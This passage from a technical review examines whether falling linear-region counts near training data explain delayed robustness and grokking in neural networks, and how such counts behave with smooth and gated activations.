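Humayun and colleagues varied one setting at a time and recorded whether delayed robustness came earlier or later.

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
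| Batch size from 64 to 512 images | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | MLP, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MLP, MNIST | Later |

As the width of a three-layer MLP grew from 20 to 1,000, the ascent began earlier and the count around training images reached a higher peak. At a width of 2,000, the peak was lower than at 1,000, even though the network had twice as many neurons whose borders could pass near an image. Humayun and colleagues suggest that having far more parameters than the task needs acts as mild regularisation.

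The results for depth are inconsistent. The 2024 paper concludes that deeper MLPs undergo region migration earlier and become robust earlier, and cites the runs with scaled initial weights among its evidence. For that kind of run, *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* reports that shallow networks started to generalise earlier than deep ones, and that depth made the count drop faster once it had begun to drop. One possible explanation is that a faster drop was mistaken for an earlier one. Another is that depth hastens robustness but delays accuracy on ordinary test images. The word "earlier" in the table does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

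Humayun and colleagues infer that region migration happens sooner with larger batches because the gradient is less noisy. A gradient averaged over 512 images varies less from step to step than one averaged over 64. But a network trained with the larger batch also processes eight times as many images per step. If robustness begins after half as many steps, the network has still processed four times as many images. The comparison would have to be repeated at an equal number of images before the effect could be attributed to noise.

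Most of the MNIST runs use a sixtieth of the available images. With more correctly labelled images, robustness came earlier, and *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* reports that the rise in local complexity gradually disappeared. The rise and late fall on MNIST are therefore partly a result of the small training set. Small training sets also meant long delays in the arithmetic runs of Power and colleagues.

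### Random labels

In the most informative of these experiments, Humayun and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels, so two nearly identical pictures of a seven might be labelled 2 and 9. An MLP can memorise these labels, but however long it trains, it can't predict the label of a new image better than chance (10% for ten classes), because there is no pattern to generalise.

The count still went through an ascent and a late second descent. With more images to memorise, the ascent lasted longer and peaked higher around training and test images, and the second descent came later. The count around random points changed less. Humayun and colleagues also tracked these networks' accuracy under attack, and they report that the extra images delayed robustness but did not prevent it.

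Region borders can move away from the training data even if the labels are random. Suppose coin tosses assign the labels A, B, B and A to the training inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. A piecewise affine function can be flat around each point and switch steeply between classes near 0.5 and 2.5. No region border is then close to a training point, and slightly changing a training input does not change its predicted class. But the function predicts the class of a new input no better than guessing, because the labels follow no rule.

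The second descent also occurs in the random-label runs, where generalisation is impossible, so someone who relied on the count alone would have kept training that network in the false expectation that it would generalise. These runs are still compatible with the claim that the descent always precedes delayed generalisation, since that claim only rules out generalisation without the descent. The result fits better with the idea that migration begins after the network has fit the training set, because harder memorisation takes longer and the descent comes later. Robustness around memorised examples can then improve whether or not the network has learned anything about digits.

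These results are limited to MLPs on MNIST. The evidence for migration in these runs is the fall in the count, whereas the published SplineCam slices come from networks trained on correct labels. A random labelling requires many more switches between classes, so its decision boundary would be longer and closer to the images, and the borders might be arranged quite differently around it.

Another complexity measure behaves differently. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) estimates the complexity of a network's weights with the block decomposition method, which searches for short descriptions of small pieces of data and combines them. The estimate dropped when a network grokked but stayed high when the labels were random. A measure that separates these two cases is a more useful sign of generalisation, but a fair comparison would require computing both measures in the same runs.

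### Is the late robustness real?

Most of the evidence for delayed robustness comes from PGD, and a long training run makes PGD more likely to miss an alteration that would fool the network. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. Its gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD stuck at the original image. Accuracy under attack would then rise late in training, at the same time as the regions around the data become larger and flatter, even if the network were as easy to fool as before.

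One reason to take this seriously is that CIFAR10 classifiers trained without adversarial examples normally lose nearly all their accuracy at ε = 8/255 (about 0.03 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Humayun and colleagues trained their ResNet18 without adversarial examples, yet by the end of training its accuracy under PGD was close to its accuracy on unaltered images. The attack used ten steps of 0.0156 on every dataset except MNIST, where it used a hundred steps.

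They therefore repeated the test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. One uses a loss that does not vanish as the network grows more confident. Another ignores gradients and searches by trial and error, using only the network's outputs. Accuracy under AutoAttack also increased during the late phase. Humayun and colleagues conclude that delayed robustness is universal, but one additional kind of attack is not enough to establish that. The result does make it unlikely that vanishing gradients explain the whole effect. The size of the real gain remains unclear, and even AutoAttack can be misleading, since some classifiers do well against it but fail almost completely against an attack designed for them.

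### Replications

Two other groups have since observed the late fall. Patel and Montúfar trained an MLP of the same size, four layers of 200 neurons, on 1,000 MNIST images, and measured the border density instead of the crossing count. They set the initial weights at twice the standard size for ReLU networks. The border density dropped late in training as accuracy on adversarial examples rose. They saw both changes again with initial weights at one and three times the standard size, so the result did not depend on unusually large initial weights.

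Both measures dropped, although only the border density depends on the scale of the weights. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the borders moved away from the data than a repetition with the same measure would be, but the two groups measured different training runs.

Patel and Montúfar also found a late drop in border density in MLPs trained on CIFAR10 and Imagenette, though MLPs classify such photographs much less well than CNNs do. The density also fell late in training in a regression experiment, where an MLP learned to predict two numbers from a hundred, with inputs and outputs drawn from correlated Gaussian distributions. A regression network has no decision boundary for the borders to gather around, so migration towards the boundary may be how a more general late simplification appears in classifiers.

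Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the crossing count and used AutoAttack as their main test of robustness. Their MNIST network was an MLP with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The count fell as accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.03 rose. This is a mild attack for MNIST, where the usual limit is 0.3. SplineCam slices before and after the fall resembled the original ones. They report the same pattern in a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and in several transformers.

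They also propose a mechanism involving what they call massive activations, a few values passed between layers that become far larger than the rest late in training. The distance from a layer's input x to a neuron's border is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias, and the second entry of x is always less than a tenth the size of the first. The distance is then at least 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 times the size of the first entry, so it is at least 0.52 when that entry is 1 and at least 52 when it is 100. One large entry can therefore move the input away from every border in the layer at once, provided that each neuron gives it enough weight compared with the other entries. Residual connections carry the large value to later layers, where it has the same effect.

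To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the dominant activation in a trained residual MLP to zero and redrew the last layer's partition. The borders were dense around the data again. This confirms that the large activation accounts for the distance between data and borders in that network. It is weaker evidence about how training produces robustness, because deleting the largest entry gives the layer inputs it never received during training.

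The mechanism also doesn't explain the dense band along the decision boundary in the original observation, only the empty space around the data. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual connections, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not persist through the network. The MLPs and CNNs of Humayun and colleagues had no residual connections, but their counts still fell, so large activations carried from layer to layer cannot be the only cause.

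### The disagreement about weight decay

The two groups that varied the strength of weight decay reached opposite conclusions about its effect on timing. Humayun and colleagues also describe the effect differently in different parts of their paper. Their summary of interventions says that delayed robustness in an MNIST MLP comes later when weight decay rises from 0 to 1. Their main text says that the effect is non-monotonic in a five-layer CNN on CIFAR10, with some amounts of weight decay hastening region migration and others delaying it. Their appendix, like the precursor, says that more weight decay delays or removes the second descent in the same CNN. The text cites one figure for the CNN, but the figure's caption names the MNIST MLP.

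Patel and Montúfar trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on part of MNIST, at several strengths of weight decay. With stronger weight decay, the border density dropped earlier and ended lower. Their theory gives an upper bound that grows like log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay, so they compared the final densities with a quantity of that form. A linear fit explained about 70% of the variation between runs (R² = 0.6972).

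Both groups associate more weight decay with fewer borders near the data at some stage of training, though they disagree about when the late drop begins. *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* reports that strong weight decay shortens the ascent in local complexity and lowers its peak. If few borders accumulate around the data, few can later move away, which may be why the second descent is missing.

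Several differences between the experiments could account for that:

- **Strength.** A weight decay of 1 is a hundred times the value that Humayun and colleagues normally used on MNIST. If the effect really is non-monotonic, moderate values could bring the drop forward and extreme ones could prevent the network from fitting the data well enough to reach it.
- **Depth.** Region migration in the deeper MLPs took place mostly in the later layers. A network with a single hidden layer has none of these and may simplify in another way.
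- **Measure.** Weight decay could produce an early drop in the border density of some networks without moving a border, because shrinking a neuron's incoming weights and bias together lowers its term wherever the pre-activation is smaller than the noise level σ.

The last possibility is the easiest to test, because both measures can be computed at the same checkpoints of the one-hidden-layer network. If the crossing count also dropped earlier with more weight decay, the choice of measure would not be the explanation, and the next step would be to add layers while keeping the range of weight decay fixed.

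## Why should fewer regions near the data go with robustness or generalisation?

Humayun and colleagues attribute both grokking and delayed robustness to the network becoming linear around the training points, which then lie in large linear regions. Their explanation of robustness is informal. If few borders lie near a point, the point is in a large region, where the output is an affine function of the input. The output therefore changes predictably with the input, which makes the network hard to fool.

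When there are few borders near a data point, the region around it is large, at least in the directions that the count examines. The output is predictable within that region, because moving the input by δ changes the output by exactly Aδ, where A is the region's slope. But this change can still be large, and an attacker who knows A can work out which way to move the input.

### A classifier without borders

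A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses a class by the sign of the result. It has no hidden neurons and no region borders, so both measures of local complexity are zero everywhere. Yet not every linear classifier is extremely robust, so predictable outputs are not enough for robustness.

If f is linear, its robustness at x depends on the margin, |f(x)|, and the size of the weights, w. The shortest change to x that reaches the decision boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε, as in PGD, can shift f(x) by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the attack needs an ε of at least |f(x)| divided by that sum.

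For example, suppose two linear classifiers, both with zero local complexity, have a margin of 0.5 at the same 784-pixel image. The first gives every pixel a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the second gives one pixel a weight of 0.28 and the rest zero weight. Both weight vectors have length 0.28. Changing each pixel by 0.064 is enough to change the first classifier's prediction. Changing the second's would take a change of 1.79 in its one pixel, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

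The same calculation applies inside a region of a ReLU network with one output. Suppose every point within distance r of an image lies in one region, where the network has slope A. A change to the image smaller than r can then alter the class only if the margin divided by ‖A‖ is less than r. The informal argument therefore also assumes that the slope is small compared with the margin. This may well be true around images late in training, but counting borders does not test it.

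*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) found that inputs in steeper regions were easier to attack. It ranked the correctly classified test inputs of a small ReLU network by the slope of the region around each one. A single-step attack with ε = 0.25 succeeded on all of the 50 inputs with the steepest slopes (average 6.6) and on 14% of the 50 with the flattest (average 2.2). The slope may not account for the whole difference, because the margins may also have differed between the two groups.

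Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), deliberately enlarged the linear regions during training, but their method also rewards distance from the decision boundary. A distant boundary makes the classifier robust, and large regions make that robustness easier to prove because the distance to the boundary is easy to calculate within a single region.

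There is also evidence that robust networks tend to have few borders near the data. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) examines networks trained by several methods to withstand input alterations of up to ε = 0.1. In all of them, a significant fraction of the ReLUs provably never switched within the permitted alterations of an input. This is evidence that robust training removes borders, but the linear classifier shows that having few borders does not guarantee robustness.

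The argument is weaker still for generalisation to ordinary test data. A flat region around a training image guarantees the right answer only for test images of the same class that fall inside it, and most test images are much further than the usual radius of 0.005 from any training image. Otherwise, the argument relies on a general preference for simple functions that fit the data. Patel and Montúfar expect networks with simple partitions to generalise better, but leave a bound on the generalisation gap to future work.

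### Total variation and Theorem 7

Patel and Montúfar's theory does include the slope. They define the total variation (TV) of a network with one output as the average length of its input gradient over the data, again with noise in the biases:

TV = E[‖∇N(x)‖].

If the inputs to the tent network all lie between 0 and 2, its total variation is 1, ignoring the noise. For the flattened tent it is 0.01, and for a linear classifier it is ‖w‖.

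Their Theorem 7 relates total variation to the border density. Rearranged, it reads

TV ≤ (C / Lc) · (border density + corrections).

L is the number of layers, and c is a positive constant that depends on the bias noise. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. For each layer, Patel and Montúfar take the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after that layer, and C is the largest of these.

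By the chain rule, the network's slope at any input is at most the sum of the neurons' gradient lengths in any one layer, times the Lipschitz constant of the layers after it. Averaging this bound over the layers shows that TV is at most C/L times the sum of the gradient lengths of all neurons. By Theorem 2, the border density is nearly the same sum, except that it weights each gradient length by how close the neuron's pre-activation is to zero. If these weightings are not too small, a low border density means the gradients are short, so the network must be fairly flat.

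The weightings are small when the borders are far from the data. Suppose a network computes f(x) = ReLU(x + 10) − 10 and all its inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its only border is at −10, so with σ = 0.05 its border density near the data is practically zero. Yet f(x) = x on all the data, and the total variation is 1.

The theorem still holds in this example because its proof leaves out neurons whose pre-activations are further from zero than a cut-off η, and subtracts a correction for them. The correction is small here only if η is at least 10, but then c is smaller than e^(−19,000), and the theorem allows almost any slope. Region migration moves borders away from the data, so the guarantee can become weakest in the situation it is supposed to explain.

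Theorem 7 also does not apply to the crossing count, which contains no gradient lengths. If a crossing count falls, the neurons that no longer switch near the data may be as steep as before.

### From total variation to adversarial examples

Proposition 6 connects total variation (TV) with adversarial examples, for networks with a single input. Suppose a positive output means one class, the output at a point exceeds γ, and the data density is at least p everywhere within ε of the point. If TV is at most pγ, there is no adversarial example within ε.

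If the output became negative within that distance, it would have to fall by more than γ, so the integral of its absolute slope over the interval would exceed γ. Since the density there is at least p, this interval alone would contribute more than pγ to the total variation.

For example, suppose the output is 1 up to x = 1, falls linearly to −1 at x = 2 and stays there. Suppose the data have density 0.45 between 0 and 1, 0.1 between 1 and 2, and 0.45 between 2 and 3. The output changes only where the density is 0.1, so TV = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. For the point x = 0.5 with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. TV is below this limit, so the proposition rules out adversarial examples for that point.

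If the data were spread evenly from 0 to 3, TV would be 0.67 and the limit only 0.3, so the proposition would prove nothing, even though the function and its robustness at 0.5 would not change. The proposition is most useful when few data points lie where the function is steep, as we would hope between two well-separated classes.

The proof does not carry over to images. With one input dimension, an attacker can only move left or right through an interval that contains a definite share of the data. With hundreds of dimensions, a narrow, steep path to the other class may contain almost no data and so hardly affect the average. For larger networks, Patel and Montúfar instead argue that small gradients make it harder for methods such as PGD to find adversarial examples. But these methods can also fail on a network that still has adversarial examples, so their failure would not show that the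 network is robust.

### Local rank and the size of the weights

Patel and Montúfar also connect the border density with the features a network learns. When the input changes slightly, a layer's pre-activations change according to a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the layer can respond, and local rank is the average of this number over the data and the bias noise. If a layer of 200 neurons responds only to the overall brightness of an image, its local rank is 1. In practice, Patel and Montúfar count only the singular values above a tolerance, which leaves out very weak responses.

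Theorem 5 bounds local rank and border density in terms of each other, up to constants and the same kind of corrections. If the neurons' steepness is limited, low local rank keeps border density low. Low border density also limits the number of strong responses. But the theorem allows one measure to fall without the other, and the result depends on scale. Dividing a layer's weights by 1,000 can bring every singular value below the tolerance even though the layer still responds to the same directions.

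Proposition 8 is meant to explain why weight decay simplifies the partition. It bounds the border density by a constant times R^L, where R, the network's representation cost, is the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared parameters) that could produce the same function. The reasoning is that a neuron's gradient cannot be longer than the product of the sizes of the weight matrices leading to it, so small weights mean short gradients.

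This reasoning holds for the network's actual weights, but not for the smallest weights that compute the same function. The one-neuron network 0.0001·ReLU(x) has the same border density as ReLU(x), because the outgoing weight does not affect border density. But 0.0001·ReLU(x) is the same function as 0.01·ReLU(0.01x), so its representation cost is at most 0.014, compared with 1.41 for ReLU(x). Shrinking the outgoing weight further would bring the stated bound below the actual border density.

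The part of the argument about weight decay still holds, because weight decay acts on the actual weights. However, it gives only an upper bound on border density. Lowering that bound does not lower a density that is already well below it, nor does it determine when in training the density will fall.

### Measurements and the scale of the initial weights

Border density and local rank agreed most closely in the regression experiment on Gaussian data. Patel and Montúfar ran it six times, each with a different random relationship between inputs and outputs. The correlation between border density and local rank was 0.852 at layer 2, 0.957 at layer 3 and 0.985 at layer 4.

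These are correlations between quantities that both drop sharply late in training, and any two such curves will correlate strongly. The task also makes a shared drop more likely. If inputs and outputs are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction is a linear function of the inputs, and with two outputs its rank is at most 2. A network that approaches this solution can lose both region borders and rank, because that solution has no borders and low rank. On MNIST, local rank behaved in a more complicated way, but it also dropped at about the time that local complexity fell for the second time and robustness rose.

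The evidence on total variation depends on the initial weights. In Patel and Montúfar's MNIST experiment with twice the standard initial weights, total variation fell late in training along with the border density, as expected from the theory. With the standard initial weights, total variation sometimes increased, even though the border density still fell and robustness still rose.

Researchers often study grokking with larger initial weights because these can separate training into two stages. In the "lazy" or kernel stage, the network fits the data while its weights hardly move. Patel and Montúfar prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the change in border density during this stage is at most proportional to the distance the weights have moved. In the later "rich" stage, the weights change substantially, and the partition can change with them. Patel and Montúfar offer this account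 as a heuristic for the late drop, because the two-stage result they borrow requires a smooth network, and ReLU networks are not smooth.

To explain the breakdown at standard initial weights, they point out that Theorem 7 limits total variation only relative to C. If C grows, total variation can rise while the border density falls. They estimated C by multiplying the weight matrices together, and total variation divided by this estimate did fall along with the border density. Eight repetitions gave similar results. They call the estimate crude because it treats every neuron as active. For the tent network, it would give a slope of 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, although the tent's slope reaches 1.

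The reply supports the theorem but weakens it as an explanation of robustness. In those runs, the network became more robust while its average slope increased, so a fall in total variation cannot be the reason. The linear classifier suggests that the explanation might be missing the margin. Multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by 10 makes both total variation and the margin ten times larger, but leaves every decision, and therefore every adversarial example, unchanged. Enlarging a network's outputs continues to reduce cross-entropy loss after the network has classified everything correctly, so slopes and margins may both grow late in training. Dividing the slope at each point by the margin there would show whether the network had become flatter in the sense that matters for robustness.

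### Delayed generalisation with a single region

A model can generalise late even if its number of linear regions never changes. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied a linear "student" trained to imitate a fixed linear "teacher" from random examples. They count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a fixed limit. The student has one linear region throughout training, so its local complexity is always zero.

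The delay arises because a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others. If the training inputs have variance ν along some direction, the student's error in that direction is proportional to e^(−2ηνt) after t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. The error's contribution to the test loss is proportional to its square, e^(−4ηνt), since new inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. Its contribution to the training loss is ν times as large. An error in a direction of low variance therefore hardly affects the training loss, and for the same reason training corrects it slowly.

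The following illustration has two directions, with training variances of 1 and 0.01 and an initial error of 1 in each. Time is in units of 4ηt.

| Time | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.905 |
| 230 | 0.0010 | 0.100 |
| 691 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

If accuracy reaches 95% when the loss is 0.001, training accuracy gets there at time 230 and test accuracy at 691. The test loss falls at the same steady rate from shortly after the start, and at time 691 it reaches the level at which most answers count as correct. Levi and colleagues conclude that the sudden rise in test accuracy is an artefact of the accuracy measure and need not mark a change from memorising to understanding.

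They also derive the length of the delay:

Δt ≈ log(1/(1 − √(d/N))) / (2η(1 − √(d/N))²).

With 1,000 inputs, a learning rate of 0.01 and a very strict error limit, this gives about 40 steps for 10,000 examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples. The delay is longest when there are about as many examples as inputs, because some directions then have almost no variance in the training set. With fewer examples than inputs, some directions have no variance, and without weight decay the student never generalises perfectly.

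*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves a delay in the error itself, which avoids the objection that the earlier derivation applies an artificial accuracy threshold to a regression problem. Xu and colleagues also consider that derivation insufficiently rigorous. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, in models with more parameters than examples. Some combinations of parameters then have no effect on the training outputs, so fitting the training data doesn't change them. Only weight decay shrinks their random initial values, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, halving them takes about 6,900 steps. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and parameters, a small enough λ can make the delay between fitting and generalising arbitrarily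 long.

A delay can also occur in ordinary classification accuracy. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, analysed a linear classifier with a bias, trained on two classes that a boundary through the origin can separate. Late in training, the support vectors, which are the training points closest to the best boundary, dominate the updates. If one class has many more of them, they pull the bias away from zero and displace the boundary. The bias then settles at a fixed value while the weights keep growing in proportion to log t, so the displacement, |b|/‖w‖, shrinks slowly. The displacement at step 1,000 may not halve until step 1,000,000.

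The weights in this model also turn towards the direction that gives the largest margin, which is the smallest distance between the boundary and any training point. A linear classifier can therefore become more robust around its training points long after it has classified them all correctly, again without a change in local complexity.

A late fall in local complexity is thus not necessary for delayed generalisation, and the random-label runs showed that it is not sufficient either. Humayun and colleagues' explanation, that grokking occurs because the network becomes linear around the training points, cannot apply to a model that is linear from the start. They could limit their claim to deep networks, where the fall did precede grokking in the runs they report, and the linear results would not contradict it. But even in a deep network, generalisation might be late because training corrects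 some errors slowly, as in the linear student, while the borders move for another reason.

Only the link to robustness in ReLU networks still has support. In several of these networks, local complexity fell late in training while accuracy under attack rose. A smaller slope relative to the margin would explain the higher accuracy, but the fall in local complexity is only indirect evidence that the slope shrank in this way.

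## What does the count mean when the activation is smooth?

GELU, SiLU and tanh have no kinks. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. SiLU multiplies z by the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. All three are analytic, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. A network built from analytic functions is also analytic. If it were affine on any patch of the input space, it would be affine everywhere, so in practice it has no linear regions.

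The crossing count can still be computed when the activation is smooth, because the method only records the signs of pre-activations. Humayun and colleagues derive it for ReLU "without loss of generality". This is fair for leaky ReLU, which also has its kink at zero. But GELU is smooth at zero, so a GELU network doesn't change abruptly where a pre-activation changes sign.

Even a network without an activation function has a crossing count. Humayun and colleagues tested a 50-layer linear network with 400 neurons per layer. Its function has a single linear region, but the count at the origin was about 20,000. The earlier ReLU example also works with GELU, which is smooth. GELU(x) − GELU(−x) equals x everywhere, but both neurons change sign at zero.

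### What one crossing is worth

If a neuron's weight vector has length 1, moving at right angles across its zero, from a distance of r = 0.005 on one side to the same distance on the other, takes the pre-activation from −0.005 to 0.005. A ReLU neuron's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while a GELU neuron's slope rises from 0.496 to 0.504, a change of 0.008. 125 such GELU crossings would bend the function as much as one ReLU crossing does. The method's random directions usually move a point toward a given zero by much less than r, so most recorded crossings change a GELU neuron's slope by even less than 0.008.

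The second derivative describes how quickly the slope changes. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives it for GELU:

GELU''(z) = φ(z)(2 − z²),

where φ is the standard bell curve. It is largest at zero, where it is about 0.80, and changes sign at ±√2. Between those two points the slope rises from −0.13 to 1.13, so the main bend is about 2.8 units wide, compared with 0.01 for the neighbourhood. For tanh,

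tanh''(z) = −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)),

which is zero at z = 0 and largest in size near |z| = 0.66.

The table shows how much a neuron's slope changes when its pre-activation increases by 0.01, centred on four different values.

| Activation | z = 0 | z = 0.66 | z = 1.41 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0 | −0.0011 |
| SiLU | 0.0050 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 0.0005 |
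| tanh | 0 | −0.0077 | −0.0037 | −0.0014 |
| Does the sign of z change? | Yes | No | No | No |

A ReLU neuron bends exactly where its pre-activation z changes sign. With GELU and SiLU, the sign change is at the centre of a wide bend, so a neuron at z = 0.1 bends almost as much as one at z = 0 but doesn't add to the count. With tanh, the sign changes in the middle of the function's rise, where the rise is closest to linear. If training moved many tanh pre-activations from 0 to 0.66, the count would fall even though the neurons became more curved at the data.

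Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, argue that an earlier measure for ReLU networks, which counts the regions along a path between two inputs, cannot be directly generalised to curved activations such as tanh and sigmoid. They therefore approximate each neuron's activation with straight pieces, using as few as a chosen error allows and fitting them to the values that neuron receives. They then compute an upper bound on the number of linear regions in the resulting network.

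This method adds pieces where the activation curves. With an allowed error of 0.01, one straight line is enough for tanh between −0.3 and 0.3, even though z changes sign there. More pieces are needed between 0.3 and 1.5, where z stays positive, because the best single line is off by about 0.06. Hu and colleagues found that their measure tended to rise during training as networks overfitted, and that penalties on the weights limited this rise. However, the number of pieces depends on the allowed error, and the bound describes the whole network rather than the neighbourhood of a data point.

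### Larger weights sharpen the bend

A smooth neuron can behave almost like a ReLU if its weights are large. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* shows that GELU(z) differs from z by at most φ(z), the standard normal density, when z is positive. Together with the symmetry of GELU, this implies that GELU(αz)/α is within 0.4/α of ReLU(z) for every z, so the difference shrinks toward zero as α grows.

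The next table shows the earlier GELU neuron with its incoming weights multiplied by α and its outgoing weight divided by α. The neighbourhood still extends 0.005 to each side of the zero.

| α | Change in slope across the neighbourhood | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1 |

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the neuron's zero in the same place. With ReLU, this rescaling doesn't change the network's function, so the count should stay the same. With GELU, it does change the function. At z = 0.5, for example, GELU(z) is 0.35 and GELU(10z)/10 is 0.50. The same first-layer count can therefore describe neurons whose output is nearly straight across the neighbourhood or neurons whose output is nearly kinked there. In deeper layers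 the zeros may also move, because the earlier layers compute something different.

If weights grow during training, a smooth network can bend more sharply at its zeros without changing the first-layer count. Weight decay can have the opposite effect. Two networks with equal counts are therefore comparable only if their neurons also have similar weights.

### Gated units

Many recent language models, including Llama 3, use SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input, a gate g and a value v, and outputs SiLU(g)·v. The crossing count was not designed for units with two pre-activations. Counting sign changes in g is the natural choice, since only g passes through the activation function, but this doesn't capture the curvature that comes from multiplying by v.

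This is easiest to see if ReLU replaces SiLU in the gate. With g = x and v = x − 1, the output is zero for negative x and x² − x for positive x. The gate changes sign at x = 0, where the slope jumps from 0 to −1. The value changes sign at x = 1, where the output crosses zero without a kink. Counting only the gate's sign changes gives the correct number of kinks, and counting the value's as well gives one too many. Neither count reflects the curvature of the parabola, whose slope changes at every positive x.

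A gated network can therefore lack affine pieces even if its activation function is piecewise linear. The size of the kink where the gate switches also depends on v, and there is no kink if v is zero there. In SwiGLU the gate is also smooth, so a sign change in g does not mark a border, and the unit may bend most somewhere else.

### Soft choices between regions

*From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) presents a theory that gives sign changes a meaning in some smooth networks. It treats a ReLU neuron as choosing the larger of two affine maps, z and 0. Let t be the share given to z, with 1 − t going to 0. ReLU sets t to 1 when z is positive and to 0 when z is negative. This hard choice carries no information about how close the input is to the border.

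They make the choice soft by treating t as the probability that the input belongs to the first region. The same t maximises

t·z + H(t),

where H(t) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when both maps have equal shares. The solution is t = s(z), and the neuron's output, t·z + (1 − t)·0, is z·s(z), which is exactly SiLU. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this function the sigmoid gated linear unit, but it has only one pre-activation, unlike SwiGLU. GELU has the same form with t = Φ(z).

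They also introduce a parameter β that weights the first term by β and the entropy by 1 − β. The share becomes t = s(βz/(1 − β)). At β = 1 the choice is hard and the neuron is a ReLU. At β = 1/2 it is SiLU, and at β = 0 both maps always have equal shares, so the output is z/2 and the neuron is linear. Values of β between 0 and 1 give the swish activation. A sigmoid neuron outputs the probability itself, and tanh is a rescaled sigmoid.

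On this account, a SiLU neuron changes sign where the two maps have equal shares, and the crossing count is the number of neurons whose dominant map changes near a data point. But the dominant map can change when the mixture barely does. For the neuron with weights of length 1, the share given to z rises only from 49.9% to 50.1% across the neighbourhood.

The theory also describes only what a neuron computes with given weights, so it does not predict that training will move zeros away from the data. The experiments in *From Hard to Soft* instead test a consequence of the theory, that making a layer's weight vectors orthogonal improves accuracy.

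Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, used β to smooth networks that others had already trained. They replaced every ReLU with the average of swish and softplus, another smooth version of ReLU. Swish alone lowers the average output and softplus alone raises it, so averaging them reduces the shift. They tried values of β from 0.5 to 0.99 without retraining any weights. At β = 0.9, crossing zero in the usual neighbourhood changes the slope by about 0.035, compared with 1 for the original ReLU. (They also claim that the network becomes linear at β = 0. Their formula does not quite do this, because the softplus half stays curved, but none of the experiments go that low.)

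This slightly improved resistance to attacks that limit the change in each pixel. For a ResNet18 at β close to 0.9, accuracy under attack rose from 11.2% to 14.9% on CIFAR10 and from zero to 7% on ImageNet. Under attacks that limit the total length of the change, the original ReLU did best on both datasets. These figures are optimistic because Hu and Balestriero chose β by its performance on the test data.

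Changing β does not alter the first layer's pre-activations, so the first-layer crossing count cannot change. The counts in deeper layers may change because those layers receive different inputs. Robustness can therefore improve when the bends become softer, even though no zero moves in the first layer. These experiments change β only after training, so they do not show what would happen if the network were trained with a different β.

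### The GELU runs on MNIST

Humayun and colleagues trained GELU MLPs of width 200 and depths 3, 4 and 5 on MNIST. They computed the crossing count around 1,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 random points, and report that it changed during training much as it does in ReLU networks. They report the same for a GELU transformer. They compare only the shapes of the curves and give no numbers for how closely they agree. Still, the late fall in the count evidently does not require an activation with a kink.

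One explanation is that the same process moves the zeros in GELU and ReLU networks. Region migration may reflect how classifiers simplify late in training, whatever their activation. If so, neurons in GELU networks might also end up changing sign near the decision boundary, and the count would fall as it does in ReLU networks.

The count may instead follow the statistics of the pre-activations. Anything that makes |z| larger relative to the length of its gradient lowers the count, whether or not the function bends less. A growing bias or the massive activations that Fahradyan and colleagues found can do this.

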